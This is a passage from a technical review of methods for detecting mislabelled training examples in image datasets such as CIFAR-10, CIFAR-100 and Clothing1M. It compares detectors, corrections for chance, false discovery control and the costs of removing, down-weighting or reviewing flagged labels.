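| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 58.4% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 99.6% | 93% |

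After two epochs, the flagged share is within 1.5 percentage points of the true noise rate in every row except the first. By the end of training, the audit flags fewer examples than there are errors, but nearly all the examples it flags are mislabelled. The flagged share is then a lower bound on the noise rate, which helps someone decide whether to accept a batch of labels.

Precision stays high even at 5.2% noise because the final audit flags only about 0.2% of the correct labels, but the audit misses three quarters of the errors. Cleanlab, which trained four additional networks for this comparison, found about 66% of the errors at a precision of 83%. Auditing the epoch-2 checkpoint instead lowers precision. It flags at least 8.9% of the images when only 5.2% are mislabelled, so at most 58% of its flags can be right.

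Recall on human labels falls steadily from 72% to 24% as the noise rate falls, probably more because the remaining errors are harder to detect than because there are fewer of them. Majority voting removes a mistake that only one of the three workers made, so the errors left in the low-noise labels tend to be on confusing pictures. With symmetric noise, where the errors are random at every rate, recall hardly changes.

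The lowest noise rate in these experiments is 5.2%, but results on the official labels allow a rough estimate of precision at lower rates. On the official CIFAR-10 labels, the audit flagged 1.3% of images after epoch 2. If it flagged correct labels at that rate and found 90% of the errors, its precision at 1% noise would be about 0.41. On CIFAR-100, where it flagged 9.0% of the officially labelled images, precision would be about 0.09 under the same assumptions.

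Cleaning a dataset also improves accuracy less when fewer of its labels are wrong. Li and colleagues removed the images flagged by the final audit and retrained ViT-S. At 60% symmetric noise, test accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%, while removing the same number of random images raised it only to 49.9%. At 20% symmetric noise, it rose from 90.6% to 98.1%. On the labels with 5.2% errors, it rose from 96.6% to 97.0%, and with the official CIFAR-10 labels it fell by 0.1 percentage points.

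### Correcting for chance

As the share of wrong labels rises, a method can miss a smaller fraction of them even though it does worse relative to random flagging. In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, each method flags as many examples as there are wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the mean logit margin missed 7.1% of the wrong labels at 20% symmetric noise, where it flagged 20% of the images, and 5.6% at 50% noise, where it flagged half of them. Random flagging would have missed 80% and 50% of the wrong labels, respectively.

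Dividing the share of wrong labels missed by 1 − d, the share that random flagging would miss, corrects for this. A result of 0% means perfect detection, and 100% means detection is no better than chance.

| Dataset and noise | Noise rate | Missed | Missed by random flagging | Missed relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 7.1% | 80% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 50% | 5.6% | 50% | 11.3% |
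| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 9.0% | 80% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 50% | 8.1% | 50% | 16.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.0% | 23.9% | 91% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40.2% | 13.1% | 60% | 21.9% |

Relative to chance, the mean margin did worse at 50% symmetric noise than at 20% on both datasets. The chance-corrected error equals the share of wrong labels missed plus the share of correct labels flagged. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.9% at 20% noise (7.1% missed plus 1.8% flagged) and 11.2% at 50% noise (5.6% each).

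We can estimate how much the signal itself weakened by assuming that the scores of correct and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width. If the curves had stayed as far apart as they were at 20% noise, the method would have missed about 3.7% of the wrong labels at 50% noise. It missed 5.6%, so the scores separated correct from wrong labels less well at 50% noise, and flagging more examples hid this decline.

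For human labels, correcting for chance removes most of the apparent advantage of heavy noise. The share of wrong labels missed is nearly twice as high on the majority-vote labels as on the "worst" ones, but relative to chance the shares are 26.2% and 21.9%, respectively. The remaining difference may come from the kind of error, since the "worst" labels include many slips that the other two workers did not make.

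### Early and late scores under heavy noise

The AUC doesn't depend directly on how common wrong labels are, so a change in AUC between noise rates reflects a change in the scores. The next table gives Li and colleagues' results for ViT-S on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| Score | AUC, 20% noise | AUC, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, epoch 2 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Label-swap audit, epoch 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
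| TracIn, sum over five checkpoints | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| Loss, epoch 40 | 0.929 | 0.757 |
| Gradient length, epoch 40 | 0.913 | 0.737 |
| Label-swap audit, epoch 40 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

At 60% noise, the loss at epoch 2 still separates wrong labels from correct ones almost perfectly, while TracIn's AUROC falls from 0.985 to 0.842. The probability of ranking a wrong label below a correct one rises by a similar factor for both scores, from 1.5% to 15.8% for TracIn and from about 0.1% to 0.8% for the early loss. The early loss stays more accurate because its error rate was much lower to begin with.

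TracIn also adds gradients from epochs 5, 10, 20 and 40. Memorisation is under way or complete by then, so these gradients dilute the early signal.

A simplified calculation suggests why heavy noise makes detection harder. Suppose that, early in training, a ten-class network assigns each label a probability equal to its share among examples of the same true class. At 20% noise, the true class gets 0.8 and each other class about 0.022. The squared length of the output error is then 0.044 for a correct label and 1.60 for a wrong one, a ratio of 36. At 60% noise, the true class gets 0.4 and each other class about 0.067, so the squared lengths are 0.40 and 1.07, a ratio of only 2.7.

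TracIn multiplies these numbers by the squared length of the output gradient, which varies from image to image. This variation can easily reverse a ratio of 2.7 but rarely one of 36. The loss does not contain this factor. In the same example at 60% noise, the loss is 0.92 for a correct label and 2.71 for a wrong one, so the two groups remain well separated at a good checkpoint.

TracIn's AUC also dropped for ConvNeXt-T, from 0.986 to 0.845. The drop was smaller for ViT-S on CIFAR-100, from 0.962 to 0.918, so its size depends on the data as well as the noise rate.

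Heavy noise can also make a threshold unreliable even when the ranking is still good. At 58% symmetric noise, most of the examples in each of the audit's class averages are mislabelled, which shifts the averages. After epoch 2, a rule that flagged every example that resembled another label's average more than its own caught only 4% of the training images. The label-swap rule flagged 59%, close to the true share, because it compares the same example under two labels and the shift affects both comparisons.

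### Measures of the whole training set

Some measures summarise a training run in one number that changes with the noise rate. They can indicate how many labels are wrong without identifying them. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, track how widely the per-example gradients of the last layer spread over different directions. They subtract the average gradient from each one and find the perpendicular directions along which the remainders vary. If p_k is the share of the total variation along direction k, the effective rank is

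effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

The effective rank is 4 when four directions each hold a quarter of the variation, and about 1.2 when one direction holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each. Wrong labels raise the effective rank by adding variation along directions that were weak or unused. The rank rises while the network memorises these labels and falls afterwards, a pattern that Bathula and Joshi call Fisher rank inflation.

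They trained ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images at six levels of symmetric noise, with three runs at each level:

| Noise rate | Mean peak effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 62.7 |
| 30% | 70.4 |
| 40% | 79.0 |
| 50% | 87.9 |
| 60% | 97.1 |

The peak rises with each increase in label noise, most steeply between 0% and 20%. It might therefore be a sensitive test for small amounts of noise, although the sweep tested no levels within that range. The values would need recalibrating for another network or dataset. The peak also comes late, on average at epoch 52 for ResNet-18 and epoch 101 for a vision transformer at 50% noise, and one can identify it only after the rank starts to fall.

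Each example can also be scored by how much the effective rank drops without it. On the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N, 94 of the 100 top-ranked examples were mislabelled, compared with 40% of all those tested. But those 94 were only about an eighth of the wrong labels in the test, and the score did not clearly separate most of the others from correct labels, so the AUC was only 0.61. With 50% symmetric noise, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the vision transformer to 0.81 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Bathula and Joshi say the score is not meant as a general detector.

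At the peak, the score was higher on average for mislabelled examples that the network had already memorised (0.075) than for correctly labelled examples with a high loss (slightly below zero). A loss-based detector would rank these two groups the wrong way round.

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, estimates the noise rate from the weights of a trained network, without looking at individual examples. The method takes one layer's weight matrix W, with m rows, and computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m, which measure the matrix's strength along different directions. A network that learns shared patterns concentrates its changes in a few strong directions, while one that memorises random labels needs many. The tail index measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger, and is lower when a few are much larger than the rest.

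Loftus trained a small network on MNIST three times at each of 21 noise levels, replacing 0% to 100% of the labels with random ones. The tail index of a middle layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984, where 1 is perfect prediction. The best of the simpler measures, based on the size of the weights, reached 0.149.

A version calibrated on artificial CIFAR-10 noise transferred fairly well to human labels. Loftus reports that its estimates of the noise rate were off by 3% for the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N (about 9% wrong) and by 9% for the "worst" labels (about 40% wrong). If these errors are percentage points, the first estimate was off by a third of the true noise rate. The second estimate was too low, probably because people tend to confuse certain pairs of classes, while the calibration noise was uniform.

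Calibration requires several training runs with known noise rates, so the user needs a similar dataset with trustworthy labels. The training settings also have to match those of the calibration runs. When Loftus varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay on correctly labelled MNIST, the tail index predicted accuracy with an R² of only 0.167. A change in the index could therefore reflect a different learning rate instead of worse labels. At best, the method can help a user decide whether to search for individual errors.

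### How much a network memorises

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measure how much a network memorises wrong labels. Even when a picture's true class is known, its recorded label is uncertain because it may be wrong. Their measure is the share of this uncertainty that the network's prediction removes. It is 0 if predictions don't depend on which examples are mislabelled, and 1 if the network reproduces every recorded label.

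The amount to memorise grows with the noise rate. For ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the uncertainty is

−d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d) + d log 9

This is about 1.4 bits per example at 20% noise, 2.2 bits at 40% and 2.9 bits at 60%. Computing the memorisation measure requires the true labels, so it is useful for research but not as a detector.

Baygorrea and Gomes also tested statistical complexity, which can be computed without true labels. It is the entropy of a prediction multiplied by the prediction's squared distance from an even spread over the classes, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Complexity is zero when the network gives every class the same probability or gives one class all of it. With ten classes, it is highest when the top probability is about 0.76.

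The main study consisted of 89 runs on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers and noise rates from 0% to 100%. At noise rates up to 40%, average complexity peaked before the network began to memorise wrong labels. At 60% and 80%, the peak fell within the memorisation phase. Stopping at the peak worked about as well as established rules up to 40% noise but much worse than they did at higher rates. A further 280 runs included pair-flip noise, under which the peak came within the first two epochs. A rule for choosing a checkpoint can therefore work at one noise rate and fail at another, and the user usually doesn't know the rate.

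Complexity clearly failed as a score for individual examples. Before the main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes required its AUC, using the average over the first 50 epochs, to be less than 0.02 below that of the best established score. It was 0.318 below EL2N's (95% confidence interval 0.255 to 0.381). For uniform noise between 20% and 80%, the gap was 0.481. Since no AUC exceeds 1, complexity's average there was at most about 0.52, which is roughly chance at best.

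Complexity ignores the recorded label, so a confident prediction of "7" gets the same score whether the label is "7" or "2". This cannot fully explain why complexity did worse than simpler scores, because they ignore the label too. Another reason is probably that complexity gives similar values to very uncertain and very confident predictions.

### When a class loses its correct majority

Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes, for example from truck to automobile and from deer to horse. This made 20.1% of all labels wrong, almost the same share as in their 20% symmetric setting. But it brought the affected classes closer to losing their correct majority, because only 60% of their labels were still correct.

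| Score, ViT-S | AUC, 20% symmetric | AUC, 20% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, epoch 40 | 0.929 | 0.809 |
| TracIn | 0.985 | 0.909 |
| Cleanlab | 0.998 | 0.919 |
| Label-swap audit, epoch 40 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

Concentrating the errors was enough by itself to lower the first three AUCs by 0.08 to 0.12. Cleanlab lost as much as the others, even though its networks never trained on the images they scored, because they had learned the same systematic confusion from other images. The audit kept its ranking, but its recall fell from 94% to 86%.

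The runs by Baygorrea and Gomes also stop at 40% pair-flip noise, so neither study shows how quickly detection fails between 40% and 50%. About 89% of the labels are wrong in the Clothing1M class where most methods did no better than random guessing. Flagging images at random in that class would give a precision of about 89%, so high precision in a class like this is not evidence that a detector works.

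Evenly spread noise reaches its limit at a much higher share of wrong labels, 90% for ten classes. Baygorrea and Gomes tested noise at and beyond this limit on MNIST. When they replaced every label with one drawn at random from all ten classes, about 90% of the labels were wrong and test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance. When they replaced every label with a random incorrect one, test accuracy fell to 0.5% because the networks had learned which label each digit never received. Their predictions still contained information about the true classes, but a detector that trusted them would almost never suggest the right label.

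An early audit may help locate classes that are close to the limit. After two epochs on CIFAR-100N, the share of images flagged in each class correlated with that class's true noise rate at 0.93 for ViT-S and 0.84 for ConvNeXt-T. The audit could still miss a class in which most labels are already wrong, because it uses the recorded labels to determine what each class looks like.

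## Correct labels that look wrong and wrong labels that look correct

Detectors used early in training wrongly flag correctly labelled examples that the network learns late, and they miss mislabelled examples whose wrong labels the network predicts early. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so researchers have looked for extra signals that identify each kind of example.

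### Why some correct labels look wrong

Early in training, the network improves on an example mainly by training on other examples with similar output gradients. Suppose a class has 1,000 typical pictures of dogs and 10 of dogs in unusual poses, and the similarity between two pictures' output gradients is 0.8 if they come from the same group and 0.1 if they don't. If the network's error is the same on every picture, the push towards "dog" is proportional to 1,000 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1 = 801 for a typical picture and 1,000 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.8 = 108 for an unusual one. The network's confidence in the unusual picture's label therefore grows about seven times more slowly. After a few epochs, the unusual picture still has a high loss, and its gradient is only weakly aligned with the average gradient.

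An ambiguous picture can even look mislabelled when its label is correct. In a network that only separates trucks from automobiles, one truck might have a similarity of 0.5 to the other trucks and 0.6 to the automobiles. If the classes are equally large, training on the automobiles lowers its "truck" output more than training on the other trucks raises it. Its gradient then points against the majority, as a mislabelled picture's would.

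Whole classes can look wrong for a while, which is why the label-swap audit flagged 9% of CIFAR-100's official labels after epoch 2.

### What removing hard examples costs

Until a few years ago, developers often said that their detectors did not flag hard examples as mislabelled, but they had no measure of hardness to test this. In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) built a measure of hardness into the data by making three versions of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In the first, the hard classes had few pictures. In the second, they had unusually varied pictures. For the third, the researchers altered pictures to bring them closer to the boundary between classes. About 20% of the labels in each version were wrong.

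The table shows four of the detectors tested on the version with rare classes. In that version, the hardest classes had a sixteenth as many pictures as the easiest.

| Detector | Wrong labels removed | Hard correct examples kept | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin (AUM), median threshold | 86% | 0.1% | 23.9% |
| Final loss, fitted mixture | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| Loss summed over epochs, fitted mixture | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
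| Centroid distance and agreement, fitted mixture | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |

AUM left the cleanest training set of the four, with 95% correct labels, but training on it produced the worst classifier. AUM had removed almost every example of the rarest classes, and the test weights all classes equally. This happened partly because the median threshold flags half the examples when only a fifth are mislabelled, so it removes many correctly labelled examples however good the score is.

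The detector in the last row was Forouzesh and Thiran's own. It combines the share of epochs in which the network predicts an example's recorded label with the distance between the example's features and the average features of all examples with that label. The distance is measured at the first epoch where training accuracy reaches 50%. They found that hard examples move closer to the rest of their class during training, while mislabelled ones often don't. The summed loss led to slightly better classifiers on the other two versions, but their detector led to better ones on two datasets with human errors. On CIFAR-10N, test accuracy was 89.9% with their detector and 86.2% with the summed loss. On Animal-10N, a set of animal pictures, it was 83.1% with their detector and 82.8% with the summed loss.

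*Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) keeps hard examples by training for longer and removing only the examples the network learns last. It counts an example as learned once the network has predicted its recorded label for several epochs in a row. In a test on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% symmetric noise, 96% of the 15,000 images learned last were mislabelled, compared with 76% of the 15,000 with the highest loss.

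### Confidence tracking

A rare, correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one can have the same high loss while the network's confidence in their labels changes differently during training. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues use this difference to keep correctly labelled examples that other methods reject.

For an image x and any class c, they compute the gradient x would have if its label were c and multiply it by the gradient of each training batch. A larger product means that the training step raises the network's confidence in c faster. They found that early training on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N favoured the true class even for mislabelled images, but later the recorded label had the largest product.

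Confidence tracking looks for the same pattern in the predictions, which cost almost nothing to record. For each example and each other class c, it follows the gap

gap_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t)

where p_y(t) and p_c(t) are the probabilities of the recorded label and of class c at epoch t. If every gap tends to rise, the method treats the label as probably correct. The gaps need not be positive, so an example can pass while the network still misclassifies it.

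The Mann–Kendall test decides whether a gap is rising. It compares every pair of epochs and subtracts the number of pairs in which the later value is lower from the number in which it is higher. With n epochs, this difference S has a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18 if the values are in random order. The method requires

(S − 1) / √variance > 2.33

which corresponds to a significance level of 1%. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and a gap passes if it rises in at least 284 of them. The size of each rise doesn't matter, so one very bad epoch has little effect. The 1% is not a real error rate, because a network's predictions at successive epochs are not in random order even when its label is wrong.

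Pan and colleagues train normally for 30 epochs, then only on the examples that either confidence tracking or an existing selection method accepts. The next table shows their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over four kinds of label noise. Each cell gives the value without confidence tracking, then with it.

| Existing method | Correct labels rejected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture fitted to the losses | 31% → 18% | 64.8% → 67.0% |
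| FINE (compares features within a class) | 14% → 7% | 59.0% → 60.4% |
| AUM | 16% → 14% | 65.1% → 65.9% |
| DIST (a separate threshold for each example) | 15% → 10% | 66.5% → 67.4% |

The number of false positives fell in every row, and the share of accepted labels that were correct generally held steady. Accuracy improved most under asymmetric noise, where consistent labelling mistakes make the losses of mislabelled examples overlap with those of hard, correctly labelled ones. AUM and DIST improved very little under symmetric noise.

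Confidence tracking helps most with rare examples, whose gaps rise slowly. It should help less with ambiguous ones like the truck above, whose gaps may not rise at all. Because it only adds examples to the accepted set, it cannot catch an error that the existing method missed. It also needs enough epochs before the network starts memorising wrong labels, because their gaps then rise too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some networks fit wrong labels within the first few epochs, and suggest recording predictions more often in such cases.

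The signed entropy integral relies on a similar contrast. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that predictions for hard but correctly labelled images matched the label in some epochs, while predictions for mislabelled images mostly contradicted the label throughout training.

### Wrong labels that the network learns early

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested whether the errors that early detectors miss do more harm than others. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, with the chance of an error depending on the image. They then trained a network and recorded the order in which it learned the 20,000 wrong labels. They split these into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest learned, and added each group separately to the same 30,000 correctly labelled images.

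All five training sets had the same noise rate, about 12%. New networks trained on the set with the earliest-learned errors had clearly the lowest test accuracy, and the result was similar on CIFAR-100. The average harm to the loss on correctly labelled validation images, estimated with influence functions, was 4.96 for the first 4,000 wrong labels learned and 3.01 for the last 4,000. A detector can therefore find most of the errors and still leave the most damaging ones in the training set.

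These labels are easy because the pictures resemble the wrong class. One example is an aeroplane over a large area of sea with the label "ship". Yuan and colleagues measured this in the network's features at epoch 10, on a version with 20% wrong labels:

ratio = distance to the centre of the recorded class / distance to the centre of the true class

A ratio below 1 means the picture lies closer to the wrong class. The median ratio was 0.83 for wrong labels that the network had already learned and 3.92 for the others. The ratio was below 1 for 54% of the wrong labels already learned and 5% of the others.

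Part of this difference is circular, since a network that already predicts "ship" for a picture will tend to place it near other ships. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they trained a network on only the 30,000 correct labels, then added the wrong ones. The network still learned the "earliest" group fastest, so those pictures resemble the wrong class even for a network that has not yet been trained on their labels.

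When a network misses a wrong label and trains on it, it becomes more likely to accept that label the next time, according to *Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method stores each accept-or-reject decision and uses it in the following epoch, so the network trains on choices made by an earlier version of itself. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, this gave higher test accuracy than using the decisions immediately or having two networks select examples for each other.

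### Early Cutting

Yuan and colleagues use a later model to recheck the labels that the network learned early. Their method, Early Cutting, works in rounds:

1. Train a network and record when it learns each example. Keep the examples it learns earliest.
2. Take the earliest-learned two-thirds of the kept examples.
3. Evaluate them with the network from the early-stopping epoch, when it starts to overfit.
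4. Remove every example that is in the top 10% for loss, the top 20% for confidence and the bottom 20% for gradient length.
5. Repeat for three rounds, then train a new network on what remains.

In step 4, confidence is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. When loss and confidence are both high, the network assigns high probability to a class other than the recorded one. The gradient here is taken with respect to the picture's pixels instead of the parameters, so a small gradient norm means that small changes to the picture hardly affect the loss.

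The number of examples to keep in step 1 depends on the noise rate, which the user has to estimate. At 40% noise, each round keeps about 84% of the remaining examples, which leaves about 60% of the original set after three rounds.

Rechecking can work because the later network has learned finer distinctions. At epoch 10, the network may predict "ship" from the sea alone, but not once it recognises wings. This fits the earlier experiment on 1,000 species, where the ranking of consistent errors improved between epochs 2 and 10.

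The next table compares selection with and without Early Cutting on CIFAR-10, at 40% noise of each type.

| Noise | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Extra examples removed | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
| Asymmetric | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
| Pair-flip | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Dependent on the picture | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

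In the last row, Early Cutting removed only a small part of the missed errors, about 270 wrong labels, and left more than 3,000 mislabelled images, or 12% of the selected examples. Gains of more than a percentage point from so few removals would be impressive, but the table doesn't report variation between runs, so chance may explain some of them.

An ablation test supports the choice of criteria. Accuracy was 84.6% with the full method and 83.1% without any cutting. Leaving out the loss criterion lowered accuracy to 82.4%, while leaving out either confidence or the gradient lowered it to about half a point below the full method. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, Early Cutting reached 87.4%, compared with 86.1% for *Late Stopping*. This comparison isolates the effect of cutting less well, because Early Cutting also trained two networks that learned from each other.

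The method is less reliable when classes are very unequal in size. A later network may confidently misclassify a correctly labelled example from a rare class, and that example then meets the same criteria as an easy mislabelled one. Yuan and colleagues warn that this could bias the final model against under-represented groups.

### Budgets and fitted mixtures

The simplest way to set a threshold is to flag a fixed number or share of the examples, such as the 1,000 most suspicious or the top 20%. This suits a reviewer with limited time, but the noise rate limits its precision. If 5% of the labels are wrong, flagging 20% of the examples cannot give a precision above 25%.

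Fitting a mixture of two bell curves, as DivideMix does, avoids choosing a number in advance. For each example, the method calculates

P(wrong) = d × f_w / (d × f_w + (1 − d) × f_c)

Here d is the estimated noise rate, and f_w and f_c are the heights of the curves for wrong and correct labels at the example's score. If d = 0.2 and f_w is twice f_c, the probability that the label is wrong is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the example.

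The formula's accuracy depends on how well the two curves match the correct and wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples that are hard to learn often fall under the "wrong" curve, and memorised errors often fall under the "correct" one. Forouzesh and Thiran fitted a mixture to the final losses on the two datasets with human errors. It flagged 46% of CIFAR-10N, where about 9% of the labels were wrong, but only 2.8% of Animal-10N, where about 8% were wrong.

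### Controlling the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged examples whose labels are correct. A user who accepts one false alarm in ten flags would set it at 10%. Yu, Ma and Liu (2023), in *Delving into Noisy Label Detection with Clean Data*, developed a method called BHN that keeps to such a limit, provided the user has a set of examples with labels known to be correct:

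1. Split the clean set in half and train a network on one half.
2. Use this network to compute the loss of the m examples in the other half, the calibration set.
3. Compute the loss of each of the N suspect examples, and its p-value: p = (1 + number of calibration examples with at least as high a loss) / (m + 1).
4. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α / N, where α is the chosen limit, and flag the first k examples.

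The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for running many statistical tests at once. Suppose N = 1,000, α = 10% and the 150th smallest p-value is 0.015. Since 150 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.015, the rule flags at least 150 examples. Suppose it flags exactly 150. A correct label has a p-value of 0.015 or less about 1.5% of the time, so even if all 1,000 labels were correct, only about 15 would have p-values that low by chance. That is 10% of the 150, which matches the limit set by α.

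If only a share π₀ of the suspect labels is correct, the theorem gives a tighter limit of π₀ × α. The results of Yu and colleagues, with α at 10%, are close to it:

| Dataset and noise | π₀ × α | Measured false discovery rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 4% | 3.8% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% pair-flip | 7% | 7.2% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% dependent on the picture | 6% | 6.0% | 91.2% |
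| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 4% | 4.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% pair-flip | 7% | 7.8% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% dependent on the picture | 6% | 6.5% | 73.0% |

The rule limits the rate of false alarms but does not control recall, which depends on how well the network separates correct labels from wrong ones. The limit applies to all flags together, so if one rare class has unusually high losses, most of the false alarms can fall on that class even when the limit is met.

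The clean sets in these experiments were large. On Clothing1M, Yu and colleagues used 47,570 clean images to train the network and 14,313 for calibration. In a test of different noise rates on CIFAR-10, 40% of the training images were clean. BHN beat the competing methods by a large margin, but the comparison was unequal because those methods used none of this clean data.

A small calibration set can prevent the rule from flagging anything. With m calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so for N suspect examples and a limit of α, the rule flags either at least N / (α × (m + 1)) examples or none. With 50,000 suspect examples, 500 calibration examples and a 10% limit, that minimum is about 1,000. A dataset with 500 errors would usually get no flags.

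The proof assumes that the losses have no ties, and that correctly labelled suspects are independent of each other and of the clean set and come from the same distribution as the clean examples. Photographs from a different source could have higher losses even with correct labels. A common correction gives more weight to clean examples that resemble the suspects, but *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the false discovery rate of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then exceed its limit in finite samples.

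The clean set must also be clean. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, 2026) found that wrong calibration labels make related methods either break the limit or miss many of the cases they should select. BHN can have the second problem. If 1% of the calibration labels are wrong, about half of those wrong labels rank above a typical wrong label in the suspect set, which gives it a p-value near 0.005 instead of near zero. At a 10% limit, the rule would flag that label only if it flagged at least 5% of the whole dataset.

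BHN's network never trains on the suspect labels, so BHN is not an early detector. To use the rule at an early checkpoint, one could mix the calibration examples into the noisy training set, so that the network trains on them as it does on the correctly labelled suspects. If the calibration examples were left out of training, their losses would be higher, and the suspects would seem more likely to be correctly labelled than they are. Yu and colleagues did not test this variant.

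### Removal, down-weighting and review

The best threshold depends on what happens to the flagged examples. Suppose a hypothetical set of 10,000 examples has 1,000 wrong labels, and a detector sorts the examples into four groups. The penalty is 1 for each wrong label kept, 1 for each correctly labelled example removed, and 0.2 for each human check, which always gives the right answer.

Down-weighting multiplies an example's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1, so that it affects training less. We assume a penalty of w² for each wrong label and (1 − w)² for each correct one. If a share q of a group's labels is wrong, the best weight for the group is then 1 − q. The last three columns show each treatment's net gain over leaving the group alone.

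| Group | Examples | Wrong labels | Removal | Down-weighting | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 800 | 720 | +640 | +648 | +560 |
| Suspicious | 500 | 200 | −100 | +80 | +100 |
| Slightly suspicious | 700 | 70 | −560 | +7 | −70 |
| The rest | 8,000 | 10 | −7,980 | 0 | −1,590 |

Removal is worthwhile only for the top group, where it has a precision of 90% and a recall of 72%. Review is worthwhile for the top two groups, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 92%, because a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time. Down-weighting needs no sharp threshold, since the weight falls gradually from almost 1 to 0.1 as examples become more suspicious.

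Removing an example is worthwhile when q, the probability that its label is wrong, is greater than C / (B + C), where B is the harm from keeping a wrong label and C is the loss from removing a correct one. Reviewing it is worthwhile when q is greater than the cost of a check divided by B. Precision at any given detection threshold is lower on a nearly clean dataset, so removal needs a much stricter threshold there.

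The influence estimates of Yuan and colleagues give rough values for B and C for examples that the network learns early. On average, an early-learned wrong label did 4.96 units of harm and an early-learned correct one did 2.22 units of good. Removal would help once q exceeds 2.22 / (4.96 + 2.22), or 31%. This may explain why Early Cutting could help under pair-flip noise even though fewer than half of the removed labels were wrong. Yuan and colleagues did not estimate the value of hard correct examples. If these are more useful than easy ones, as the experiment with rare classes suggests, removing late-learned examples requires stronger evidence that their labels are wrong.

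The case for down-weighting depends on the assumption that harm is quadratic in the weight. If it were linear, the best weight would always be 0 or 1, and down-weighting would never beat the better of removing and keeping the example. Low weights also delay memorisation more than they prevent it, because each step on the example is shorter but still points towards the wrong label. *Step-E* (2025) therefore leaves early training unchanged and then gradually suppresses examples that remain outliers, which gives the model time to learn hard but correctly labelled examples. LiLAW (Moturu and colleagues) instead learns how to set the weights during training.

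Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially on the ambiguous pictures that detectors tend to flag. The two relabellings of ImageNet often disagreed. For ambiguous pictures, asking a second reviewer may help more than lowering the detector's threshold.
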